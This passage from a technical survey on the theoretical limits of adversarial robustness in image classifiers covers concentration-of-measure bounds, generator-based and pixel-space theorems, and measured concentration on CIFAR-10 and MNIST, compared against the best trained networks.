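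The CIFAR-10 limit is close to the size of the usual attack. It is a tenth of an image's norm, which is an l2 distance of about 1.4 if we measure the norm from mid-grey and about 3 if we measure it from black. The Gaussian calculation above gave 10.3 because it concerned errors within one class. Here, ten labels divide one continuous cloud of images, so many images inevitably lie near a boundary. If real classes have gaps between them, a classifier can put its boundaries in the gaps, and this argument no longer applies.

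### Gaps between classes

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, show how gaps affect the Lipschitz constant. They prove that for any generator with Gaussian latent variables and Lipschitz constant L, a region of probability α expands to at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L)

This is the Gaussian formula with L in place of s, and it contains neither the latent, the ambient nor the intrinsic dimension. Suppose the data form two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance m apart. A generator that reproduces them exactly must have

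L ≥ σ · exp(m²/8σ²)

The generator's Lipschitz constant L is at least 7.4σ for cluster centres 4σ apart and at least 270,000σ for centres 10σ apart, because the generator has to stretch a thin slice of latent space across the nearly empty gap between the clusters. If the clusters lie on entirely separate surfaces, no Lipschitz generator can reproduce them, and the bound does not apply.

Even without gaps, the generator bound can't be stronger than the Gaussian one for data with the same covariance. *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (Tam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variance of the generated data in any direction is at most the average squared steepness of the generator in that direction. L is therefore at least s. If a generator reproduces the covariance of a CIFAR-10 class, the distance within which the bound guarantees that an attacker can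 raise a 1% error to 50% is at least 74% of the typical distance.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, dealt with the gaps by using a separate generator for each class. They also replaced the global Lipschitz constant with a local one. For all but a small fraction δ of latent vectors, moving to any point within a radius ρ must change the image by at most L_i times the distance moved. If class i has probability p_i and error rate α_i, the adversarial risk for changes up to ρL_i is at least

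Σ p_i · Φ(Φ⁻¹(α_i) + ε/L_i) − δ

If every class has the same constant, this bound is lowest when the errors fall in as few classes as possible. With ten equal classes and an overall error of 1%, all the errors could fall in one class, making the classifier wrong on 10% of it. The formula then gives an adversarial risk of at most 10%, however large the change, because errors in one class do not expand into the others.

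On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues estimated a local constant of 27 for a single generator of all ten digits. With that value, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues is vacuous for l2 changes below 3. When each digit had its own generator, the constants for digits 0 to 4 were between 7.8 and 10.3. Zhang and colleagues then trained networks on generated images, using several methods for improving robustness, and compared the networks' robustness with the theoretical limits.

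| Generated dataset | l2 change | Upper limit on accuracy under attack | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The limits assume that, before any attack, the error rate is 1.5% for MNIST and 15% for the ImageNet classes. They match what the formula gives when every class has the same error rate. If the errors fell in as few classes as possible, the lowest limit in the table would rise from 80% to about 84%. Concentration therefore accounts for only a few percentage points of lost accuracy, while the networks lost tens of points.

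The true limits are probably higher still. Zhang and colleagues estimated each constant L by comparing 1,000 latent vectors with 2,000 random neighbours each. Random neighbours in a space of more than 100 dimensions rarely lie in the steepest direction, so this method underestimates L. A larger L would raise the limits and widen the gap between them and the trained networks.

When Zhang and colleagues attacked the same networks with on-manifold changes only, accuracy was much closer to the limit, especially on the ImageNet classes. This shows that a classifier could come close to the limit. One that copied such a network on the data surface and gave the true label everywhere else would be as robust to all changes as the network is to on-manifold ones. But on-manifold adversarial examples are hard to find, so the attack may have missed some.

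### From generated images to photographs

Generated images only approximate real ones, so Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem that allows for the generator's error. In this version, the upper bound on the average distance to a change of label grows by that error, measured as the average distance the generated images must move to match the real distribution. The bound is informative about an attack of size 1.74 only if the error is well below 1.74. We can't check this from samples, because even the nearest CIFAR-10 images are about 12 apart.

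*Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* also reports that the responses of natural images to filters such as edge detectors have many more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance, though bounded pixel values limit how extreme they can be. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) cites a finding by Guth and colleagues that the log probabilities of real images vary widely with their content and approximately follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. For a Gaussian in thousands of dimensions, log probabilities would follow a nearly symmetric bell curve.

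Extreme values can make the Gaussian formula wrong in either direction. Suppose that along the most variable direction, 99% of images have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10. The overall s is 1.41. For a half space across this direction, the distances that raise the error to 50% are:

| Initial error | Gaussian formula with s = 1.41 | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
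| 1% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 4.4 | 12.8 |

At a 1% error rate, the rare images inflate s and make the data look less concentrated than most of the images are. At 0.1%, the error region can lie entirely among the rare images, far from all the others. The low stable rank of photographs is therefore good evidence against the calculation that assumes 3,072 equal directions, but it does not give the exact distance an attacker needs.

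A generator with Gaussian latent variables tends to miss such extremes. In *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, Tam and Dunson (2025) prove that for any finite network of this kind, the probability that a generated sample lies far from the mean in any direction falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian tail. They extend the result to diffusion models. When they trained generators on 10,000 points from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, the generated points matched the centre of the data but included no outliers.

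The theorem allows a generator with a very large Lipschitz constant L, whose tails become small only at great distances. Salmona and colleagues found that diffusion models could fit separated clusters, which simpler generators had trouble fitting. But any fixed, finite L implies some concentration, whether or not the photographs have it. A bound derived from a generator therefore depends as much on the generator's assumptions as on the data.

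## What happens to the bounds that are stated in pixel space?

Shafahi and colleagues also proved a theorem for the cube of pixel values that requires no generator and no estimate of intrinsic dimension. It depends on a class only through the density cap, U_c, which is the highest value of the class's probability density in the cube. U_c plays the same role as V_c on the sphere, and both equal 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole space.

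### The cube theorem

Take any classifier that labels every point of the cube, and a class whose label covers at most half of the volume. Draw a random image of that class. With probability at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

either the classifier gets the image wrong or the image has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of ε. The published theorem has 2π in the exponent instead of π. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct this slip from the paper's own proof.

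The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Applying the normal distribution function Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), about 0.4, so a step of √(2π)·ε in the Gaussian space moves the point in the cube by at most ε. If a region fills half the cube, the points within ε of it therefore fill at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube. The rest of the cube has volume at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), and the fraction of the class that lies there is at most U_c times that volume.

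The pixel count D does not appear in the formula, so if U_c is 1, 99% of the class is vulnerable to a change of 0.95 whether the images have 784 values or 150,528. Dimension matters only because the cube gets bigger as D grows. Two random points in the cube are about 23 apart at CIFAR-10's size and about 158 apart at ImageNet's, so 0.95 becomes a smaller fraction of that distance.

For an l2 change of 1.74, the most that the usual CIFAR-10 attack can reach, the bound is above zero only if U_c is below about 150,000. In 3,072 dimensions, a class spread evenly over a cube with sides of 0.996 already exceeds that limit, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a class that leaves just 0.4% of the brightness range unused in every pixel value.

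The formula is the same for l∞ changes, with ε as the largest change to any one value. At ε = 8/255, the bound is vacuous even when U_c is 1. A better proof wouldn't help much, because some regions expand slowly. If a region consists of all points where one chosen pixel value is below 0.5, an l∞ expansion of 8/255 adds only 3% of the cube's volume.

### Thickening the data

A surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it has no volume. If a class lies on such a surface, its density in pixel space is infinite, and so is U_c. The theorem excludes this case by assumption.

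Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can thicken the surface by adding random noise of at most ε₁ to every pixel value. The class then has positive volume and its density has a finite cap, so the theorem guarantees adversarial examples for the noisy images at some further distance ε₂. They also point out that attackers, and people who train networks on adversarial examples, often start with such a random step.

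We can calculate ε₂ for CIFAR-10. Let the noise be uniform between −8/255 and 8/255, and suppose that the class is 26-dimensional.

1. The noise around a single image fills a small cube with sides of 16/255, so its density is (255/16)^3,072.
2. The density of the thickened class at a point is that number times the share of the class whose pixel values all lie within 8/255 of the point. If the class extends evenly over a length of about 1 in each of its 26 directions, the share is roughly (16/255)^26. U_c is then about (255/16)^3,046, or 10^3,663.
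3. The bound rises above zero only when 2πε₂ · exp(πε₂²) exceeds U_c. This happens at an ε₂ of about 52.

The longest distance in the cube, between opposite corners, is 55. Two random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart, so a change of 52 is much larger than the typical difference between two images. Assuming 100 dimensions instead of 26 would lower ε₂ only to 51, because almost all of the density comes from the thousands of directions in which the data have no width except the noise.

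More noise lowers ε₂, but slowly:

| Noise added to each value | Further l2 change needed |
|---|---|
| up to 8/255 | 52 |
| up to 0.1 | 40 |
| up to 0.25 | 26 |
| up to 0.33 | 20 |
| up to 0.45 | 10 |

The second change becomes smaller than the distance between two unrelated images only after the noise has covered most of the brightness range. Thickening makes the theorem applicable to data on a surface, but the resulting guarantee is not useful for small perturbations.

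### Enlarging MNIST

A class can be vulnerable even when its bound is vacuous. Suppose that all pixel values lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and that a class is spread evenly over this small cube. U_c is then 10^3,072, so the cube theorem's bound is vacuous. But the small cube is a copy of the large one at a tenth of the size. If the class's label covers at most half of the small cube, a change of 0.095 endangers 99% of the class. That is a tenth of the change needed in the large cube, so confining the data to a tiny volume has made them easier to attack.

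Shafahi and colleagues also give an argument about dimension that does not use the density cap. They enlarge each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, D rises from 784 to 3,136. Suppose every classifier of the original digits is wrong, or can be made wrong by an l2 change of size ε, on at least a share p of some class. They prove that every classifier of the enlarged digits is then wrong, or can be made wrong by a change of size bε, on at least the same share. The converse also holds.

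A classifier for enlarged digits can also classify small ones if they are enlarged first. Enlarging turns a change of l2 size ε into one of size bε, because each altered value now appears b² times. If the combination fails at ε, the classifier for enlarged digits therefore fails at bε. Similarly, a classifier for small digits can classify enlarged ones if each block is averaged first. Averaging shrinks any change by at least a factor of b, so this combination withstands changes at least b times as large as the small-digit classifier does. The limit in l2 distance therefore grows by a factor of exactly b. The l2 norm of each digit also grows by a factor of b, so the limit relative to the image does not change.

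Shafahi and colleagues then trained networks on digits of several sizes. With standard training, the networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool than those for the originals. The limit cannot explain this, so the cause must be the training. With adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, the curve of attack success against ε was twice as wide at 56 by 56 pixels as at 28 by 28, and its width doubled again at 112 by 112, as the theorem predicts for the limit. The networks also changed suddenly from robust to vulnerable as ε grew. The researchers therefore suspect that these networks are close to the limit. The doubling is weak evidence for that, since networks that reached only half the possible robustness at every size would show it too.

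Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56-by-56 digits with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes and almost the same D, 3,136 and 3,072, but networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. So D alone does not determine robustness. They attribute at least part of the difference to a lower density cap, U_c, for CIFAR-10, because neighbouring pixels are less correlated in photographs than in enlarged digits and the images spread over more of the cube. They did not measure U_c for either dataset. The classes of CIFAR-10 may also lie closer together, which would also make its networks easier to fool.

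### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) conclude in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if most of each class lies in a very small volume. They called this property concentration, but renamed it localization in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. The shrunken cube above is highly localized, and its measure also concentrates.

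In the 2023 definition, a class is (C, ε, δ)-localized if some set S contains at least 1 − δ of its probability and has a volume of at most

C · exp(−Dε)

Suppose the data lie in a ball of radius 1, at least ε from its edge, and a classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ for l2 changes up to ε. Pal and colleagues prove that at least one class is localized, with C equal to the volume of the region with that class's label. If the K classes are equally common, all are localized, with Kδ in place of δ.

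For the proof, let A be the region with the class's label, and let S be the part of A that is at least ε from the edge of A. The robustly classified images of the class all lie in S. Let the side length of a region be the D-th root of its volume, which is the side length of a cube with that volume. Adding a ball of radius ε to every point of S gives a set that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, this set's side length is at least the sum of the side lengths of S and the ball. The ball's side length is ε times that of the whole domain, and so at least ε times that of A. The side length of S is therefore at most 1 − ε times that of A, so S has at most (1 − ε)^D of A's volume, which is less than exp(−Dε) of it.

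For pixel data, this condition is very easy to meet. Every point in the pixel cube is within 0.5 of a face, so CIFAR-10 images can all be at least 1.74 from the edge of the domain only if the domain is larger than the cube. The smallest ball that contains the cube with this margin has a radius of 29.5 and about 10^1,047 times the cube's volume. Requiring robustness to changes of 1.74 shrinks the permitted volume by a factor of about 10^81. Unless the classifier gives the class's label to only a minute part of the ball, the permitted volume is still vastly larger than the cube, and even a class of pure random noise satisfies the condition. Pal and colleagues infer from the existence of human vision that photographs are localized, but this theorem therefore provides very little support for that inference.

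The 2024 paper proves a similar result inside the cube for attackers who may change only k values, but by any amount. The volume factor is exp(−k²/D). For a CIFAR-10 image with k = 10, it is 0.97, so this condition is also weak unless k is around 50 or more.

Two classes could occupy the same small set, so localization alone is not enough to make a robust classifier possible. Pal and colleagues define strong localization, which requires each class k to have a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability. At most γ of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They prove that some classifier then has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ. It assigns the label k to every point within ε of S_k, except those also within ε of another class's set. If an image in S_k is more than 2ε from all the other sets, no change of size ε can move it out of the region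 labelled k.

This proof relies only on the gap between classes and never uses the volume of the sets. A gap of only ε can't be enough in general, although Pal and colleagues suggest that a better construction might need no more than that. If each class is a single point and the two points are 1.5ε apart, an attacker can move either one to the midpoint, where any label the classifier gives is wrong for one of the classes.

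Their example on the unit sphere shows how a class can avoid the sphere theorem's bound. The first class lies within 0.1 radians of a fixed point, with its distance from that point uniformly distributed. The second class covers the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is unbounded at the fixed point, which makes the theorem vacuous. A hyperplane separating the classes is then a fairly robust classifier. At ε = 0.01, only a tenth of the first class is vulnerable, and in 100 dimensions almost none of the second class is.

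Pal and colleagues argue that photographs do have such gaps, since a slightly altered picture of a dog does not look like a cat. They also applied the theorem to the CIFAR-10 test images alone. This is an easy case, because neighbouring images are typically about 12 apart, so a rule that memorised them all could resist changes of up to about 6 for most of them. The result has no bearing on new images. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but it too concerns a finite set of images, and one given classifier.

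In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can find the sets S_k or estimate their parameters for real data. They work out the conditions for Gaussian classes, where each S_k is an ellipsoid whose volume follows from the covariance matrix. For photographs, they apply the method to features from a pretrained network instead of to pixels. They prove that the guarantee weakens gradually if the features are only approximately Gaussian. The guarantee for the pixels depends on how much the network can magnify a small change to the image.

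### Measuring the volume of image classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure localization in pixel space and how it changes with resolution. They took three datasets of large images and shrank the images to several sizes, so that the content stayed the same across resolutions. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 pictures from ten image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each picture.

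For each class, they found the principal directions of the images and drew the smallest box, aligned with those directions, that contained them all. They report the exponent

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / D

so that e^(−λ) is the typical (geometric mean) length of the box's sides. These are the averages over classes:

| Dataset | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
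| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side of the box falls from 0.45 to 0.05 of the brightness range, and the box's volume falls from about 10^−1,067 to about 10^−35,000. The box around a whole dataset also shrinks, but less, so each class takes up a shrinking fraction of its dataset's box.

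A class that fits in a box must have a density of at least 1/volume somewhere, so U_c is at least e^(λD). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put this into the cube theorem and express the attack as a mean squared error, γ = ε²/D, the average of the squared changes to the pixel values. The bound becomes

1 − exp(−D(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(Dγ))

The bound is above zero only if γ is larger than about λ/π. For VegSeed, this threshold is 0.25 at 32 pixels and 0.93 at 96. The largest possible γ is 1, which means every black value becomes white and every white value becomes black. Actual attacks need a γ between 10^−6 and 10^−4, and sometimes less.

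The exponents are doubtful too. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and at 96 pixels D is 27,648, whereas a VegSeed class has 300 photographs. The researchers therefore made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. Three hundred photographs span at most 299 directions around their average, so the box's width in every other direction comes entirely from the alterations. The researchers describe the augmentation as a numerical device, not a sample of the true class.

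The number of copies stayed near 30,000 while D grew ninefold. When there are barely more images than dimensions, the sample has almost no variation in some directions by chance. For independent Gaussian images, this would add about 0.03 to λ at 32 pixels and 0.4 at 96, and altered copies of the same photographs are far from independent. The box introduces an error in the opposite direction, because the class occupies less volume than the box. The corners of the box are empty, and so is much of the inside if the class lies on a curved surface.

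None of this can make the bound informative. It would be informative about a mean squared error of 10^−4 at 32 pixels only if λ were below 0.001, roughly a thousandth of the measured values. The magnitude of λ is more certain than its rise with resolution.

Generative models provide a check that needs no augmentation. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports a model that encodes CIFAR-10 images in an average of 2.50 bits per pixel value, compared with 8 bits for pure noise. Each bit saved doubles the density per value, so the average log density is at least 5.50 · ln 2, or 3.81 per value. This is a lower bound because no model can encode images in fewer bits on average than the true distribution allows. The figure applies after adding noise one brightness step wide, which keeps the density finite. Taking one class at a time raises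 the average further.

| Dataset | Bits per value | Log density per value | Mean squared error the bound needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.50 | 3.81 | 1.21 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 3.01 | 3.46 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.91 | 3.53 | 1.12 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 2.59 | 3.75 | 1.19 |

All the values in the last column are above 1, so the bound is vacuous for any change that stays within the cube. On ImageNet the log density rises by only 8% from 32 to 128 pixels. This suggests that much of the steep rise in the box exponents comes from the method, although the datasets differ.

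These figures are averages, while U_c depends only on the densest point. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) examined the log densities of 50,000 ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels and found that the greyscale pictures form a separate group with much higher densities. Their three colour channels are identical, so they fill no volume in colour pixel space. A few greyscale pictures in a class therefore make U_c infinite, even if all the others are widely spread. Leaving them out and applying the theorem to the rest of the class would not help, because the average density is already far too high.

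### Attacks at different resolutions

Because the bound could not be used, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested robustness in practice by attacking trained networks. They used images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side and four networks, MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and CLIP+MLP. CLIP+MLP adds a small trainable classifier to CLIP, a large pretrained image model. They tested each network with no defence, with adversarial training, and with the image first cleaned by either compression or denoising. They trained 192 models in all.

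For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest change that caused a misclassification, and recorded the mean squared error that was enough to do this for 90% of the images. The table also gives each value as an l2 distance, in brackets.

| Model | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP+MLP, no defence | 1.7 × 10^−6 (0.15) | 9.0 × 10^−7 (0.21) | 3.7 × 10^−7 (0.27) | 1.7 × 10^−7 (0.29) |
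| VegSeed, most robust | 6.7 × 10^−4 (2.9) | 1.0 × 10^−4 (2.2) | 7.4 × 10^−5 (3.8) | 4.3 × 10^−5 (4.6) |
| Food-30, most robust | 3.2 × 10^−4 (2.0) | 1.5 × 10^−4 (2.7) | 8.7 × 10^−5 (4.1) | 5.7 × 10^−5 (5.2) |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 7.1 × 10^−5 (0.9) | 3.8 × 10^−5 (1.4) | 6.5 × 10^−6 (1.1) | 3.1 × 10^−6 (1.2) |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension increases. This is true when the perturbation is measured by mean squared error, but by l2 distance they become harder to make in every row of the table. The same attacks show opposite trends because mean squared error is the squared l2 distance divided by the dimension D, which is 39 times as large at 400 pixels as at 64.

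Whether to use mean squared error or l2 distance depends on what one wants to compare. When a picture and the change to it are enlarged together, the mean squared error stays the same and the l2 distance grows. The limit on robustness also stays at the same mean squared error, by the theorem on enlarged digits, so we would expect no change in this measure if the extra pixels added nothing. If U_c stayed the same at every size, the cube theorem's limit would stay at the same l2 distance, and the mean squared error would fall 39-fold. The falls in the table, between 6-fold and 23-fold, lie between these two cases, so the networks did become more fragile relative to the picture.

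On ResynthDB, the l2 distance needed to fool the network fell as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels for seven of the 16 combinations of network and defence, all of them using MobileNet or ResNet-50. The researchers suggest that the effect is strongest on ResynthDB because the differences between generators are faint. A 64-pixel version may have lost the finest traces, so a network would have to rely on coarser ones that are harder to disturb.

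Some of these changes are also too small to store in an ordinary image file. For the undefended CLIP+MLP at 400 pixels, the typical change to a value is about a tenth of one brightness step, and rounding to whole steps would remove most of it. An attacker who has to save the image would need a somewhat larger change.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong label. If every label covers at least a fraction V₀ of the cube, the extra l2 distance is about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For 30 labels that cover equal fractions, this is about 1 at any pixel count, so it becomes negligible relative to the size of the cube as D grows. The theorem still contains the density cap, so it is as vacuous for photographs as the original. In the experiments, targeted attacks needed on average 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared error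 of untargeted ones, or up to twice the l2 distance. The ratio fell with resolution on VegSeed and Food-30, but on ResynthDB it was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks. Because CLIP+MLP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, its network always receives 150,528 values. The mean squared error needed to fool it on VegSeed still fell tenfold, so the dimension of the network's input can't be the cause. The detail in the pictures did change, as did the number of values an attacker could adjust before the resizing.

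## What do direct measurements of concentration in image datasets show?

The bounds so far all rely on a summary of the data, such as a dimension, a variance or a density cap. The error-region theorem depends only on the concentration function h, the smallest share of the data that a region of probability α can cover after expanding by ε. We can estimate h from the images alone. For example, if a region contains 5% of the images and 7% of the images lie within ε of it, then h is at most 7% for α = 5%.

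The theorems give lower bounds on h, and hence on the damage an attacker must be able to do. Finding a region that expands slowly gives an upper bound on h, which no theorem's lower bound for the same data can exceed. Since h is never below α, a region that hardly grows shows that h is close to α. Intrinsic robustness, the best accuracy under attack that the data allow for a classifier with error rate α, is 1 − h.

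### Boxes and balls

Mahloujifar and colleagues developed the first general method for finding such regions. An exhaustive search is infeasible, so they searched families of simple shapes. They used unions of T balls for l2 changes and everything outside a union of T boxes for l∞ changes.

For l∞, they assumed that images form dense clusters, which an error region should avoid if it is to take in few new images as it expands. They ranked the images by distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, grouped the most crowded ones into T clusters, drew the smallest box around each cluster and widened each box by ε on all sides. The error region is everything outside the widened boxes. An image inside one of the original boxes is safe, because no change smaller than ε can take it out of the widened box. They then adjusted the number of clustered images until the error region held at least α of the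 data. For l2, they added balls centred on training images one at a time, each time choosing the ball whose expansion took in the fewest new images.

They prove that if T grows without limit and the sample contains at least T⁴ images, the smallest expansion within the family converges to h. The proof works because enough boxes or balls can approximate any region, and because the families are simple enough that the share of sampled images in a region is close to its true probability for all regions in the family at once. The same must be true of the expanded regions, which it is because expanding a ball gives a larger ball and expanding the outside of a box gives the outside of a smaller box. Regions defined by neural networks have no such guarantee, and when the researchers tried them, the results on training images did not carry over to new ones.

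The convergence theorem doesn't establish how close a particular estimate is to the true value. The paper's best CIFAR-10 result for 8/255 used T = 40 boxes, so T⁴ is 2.56 million, far more than the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. The search is also heuristic, so it may miss the best region in the family. But the upper bound doesn't depend on convergence, because once the region is fixed, the fractions of held-out images inside it and near it can be estimated with ordinary sampling error.

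A region containing 5.94% of held-out CIFAR-10 images grew to contain 18.13% after an l∞ expansion of 8/255. On MNIST, an l∞ expansion of 0.3 increased a region's share of the images from 1.15% to 7.24%. Concentration therefore does not prevent a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 6% error from being 82% accurate under l∞ attacks of size 8/255.

### Half spaces

Prescott and colleagues suspected that the true limit was higher, and replaced the boxes with half spaces, the regions that expand least for Gaussian data. A half space contains all points x with w·x + b ≤ 0, where w is a direction of length 1. For l∞ changes, the distance from any other point to the half space is

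(w·x + b) / (|w₁| + … + |w_D|)

The denominator matters because an l∞ change of 8/255 can move an image 1.74 towards the boundary if w gives equal weight to all 3,072 values, but only 0.03 if w depends on a single value. For a half space to expand slowly, the images must therefore vary widely along w, and w must put most of its weight on few pixels. The researchers started from the principal components of the images and raised the entries of each to various powers to change how evenly the weight was spread. For each candidate, they set b so that the half space held a share α of the images, and they kept the one that expanded least.

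The first test of both methods used 30,000 points from a 784-dimensional standard Gaussian, for which the answer is known. When a region holding 5% of the distribution is expanded by an l∞ distance of 1, the smallest share it can then hold is 25.95%. The half-space search found 26.37%, and the box search found 89.75%. So the box method can greatly overestimate h, even on simple data.

On images, the two methods gave these results, measured on held-out data:

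| Dataset | l∞ change | Boxes | Half spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 6.13% → 18.87% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

The estimated limit on accuracy under attack for CIFAR-10, with perturbations of 8/255, rises from about 82% to 93.7%. With an error rate of 5.22%, accuracy could not exceed 94.78% even without an attack, so concentration lowers the limit by at most about one percentage point. Better searches can only shrink this reduction. The result is close to the earlier illustration with a single Gaussian pixel value, where the same perturbation raised a 5% error to 6.4%.

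The attacker in this calculation may move an image anywhere in pixel space, on or off the data surface. The objection to the bounds with d in place of D was that they covered only errors on the surface, so it does not apply to the low figure.

### The best trained networks

In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their regions with an adversarially trained network by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the network's error rose from 12.70% to 52.96% under attack, while a region of about the same initial size grew only to 29.21%. On MNIST, the network's error under attack was 10.70%, close to the 8.28% that the region grew to, so they concluded that the network was near the intrinsic limit. Later work with half spaces overturned that conclusion by finding a region covering 1.25% of MNIST that grew only to 1.75%.

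Networks have improved a lot since then. In July 2026, Bunzel found that 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench averaged 53.44% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and the best model reached 75.28%. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reported 76.63% for a network with randomised behaviour. It used a version of the attack designed for such networks, which averages over 20 runs, so its result is not directly comparable with Bunzel's.

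The best RobustBench model's error rises from 6.4% to 24.7% under attack, an increase of 18.3 points. Under the Gaussian formula, the half space's growth from 5.22% to 6.28% corresponds to a boundary shift of about 0.09 standard deviations. The same shift would expand a 6.4% region to about 7.6%, so concentration forces little more than one point of the 18.3-point increase.

Some of the remaining 17 points may be unavoidable, because the benchmark, unlike the concentration theorem, also counts a network as wrong when an image's true label changes and the network correctly gives the new label. The best network is still about 15 points below the 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people.

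### Which count of dimensions fits?

We can use the l2 measurements to test the different ways of counting dimensions. Suppose that CIFAR-10 were Gaussian, with a typical distance of 14 from the mean, as before. The Gaussian inequality then predicts how far a region must grow for a given spread of variance. The table compares these predictions with the growth that Mahloujifar and colleagues measured for unions of balls. The last two columns use stable ranks of 10 and 3.2, the ends of the range implied by a participation ratio of 10.

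| l2 change | Measured growth | 3,072 equal directions | 26 equal directions | Stable rank 10 | Stable rank 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.16% → 5.53% | 26% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.49 | 5.14% → 5.83% | 62% | 7.3% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.98 | 5.12% → 6.56% | 99% | 10.1% | 7.9% | 6.6% |

Each prediction sets a minimum growth for every region, so a single region that grows less refutes it. Predictions based on the pixel count fail completely. Using an intrinsic dimension of 26 instead removes most of the error, but the predicted growth at 0.98 is still more than three times the measured growth. Predictions based on the low end of the stable-rank range match all three measurements.

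The close match is partly luck, because the participation ratio describes single classes, the distance of 14 is approximate, and photographs are not Gaussian. The ordering doesn't depend on these details. The result doesn't depend on the use of balls either, since a half space found with the older method of Gilmer and colleagues grew from 5.27% to 6.47% at the same distance of 0.98. The large spread of the images along a few directions limits an attacker on CIFAR-10 much more than the number of directions in which they vary at all.

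### Errors that a network would actually make

These regions show that a robust set of errors exists, but not how to train a classifier that makes only those errors. To build one from a half space, we would have to assign the true label to every point outside the half space and a wrong label to every point inside, which requires already knowing the true labels. Both papers leave open whether any training method could find such a classifier.

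Xiao Zhang and David Evans, who had worked on both studies, developed this objection further in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021). They point out that h doesn't depend on the labels. If we shuffled all the labels in CIFAR-10, h would stay the same, although learning would become hopeless.

They illustrate the problem with two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The region that expands least is a half space at the end of one cluster farthest from the other class. Any sensible classifier gets those points right and makes its mistakes near the boundary between the clusters. If the centres are four standard deviations apart and the attacker can move points by half a standard deviation, a region at the far end holding 5% of the data grows to 10.9%, while a band along the boundary holding 5% grows to 14%.

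To find more realistic error regions, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label)

If 60% of people call an image a cat, 30% call it a dog and the official label is "cat", the label's uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. The uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, but about 400 score above 1.2 and appear to be mislabelled.

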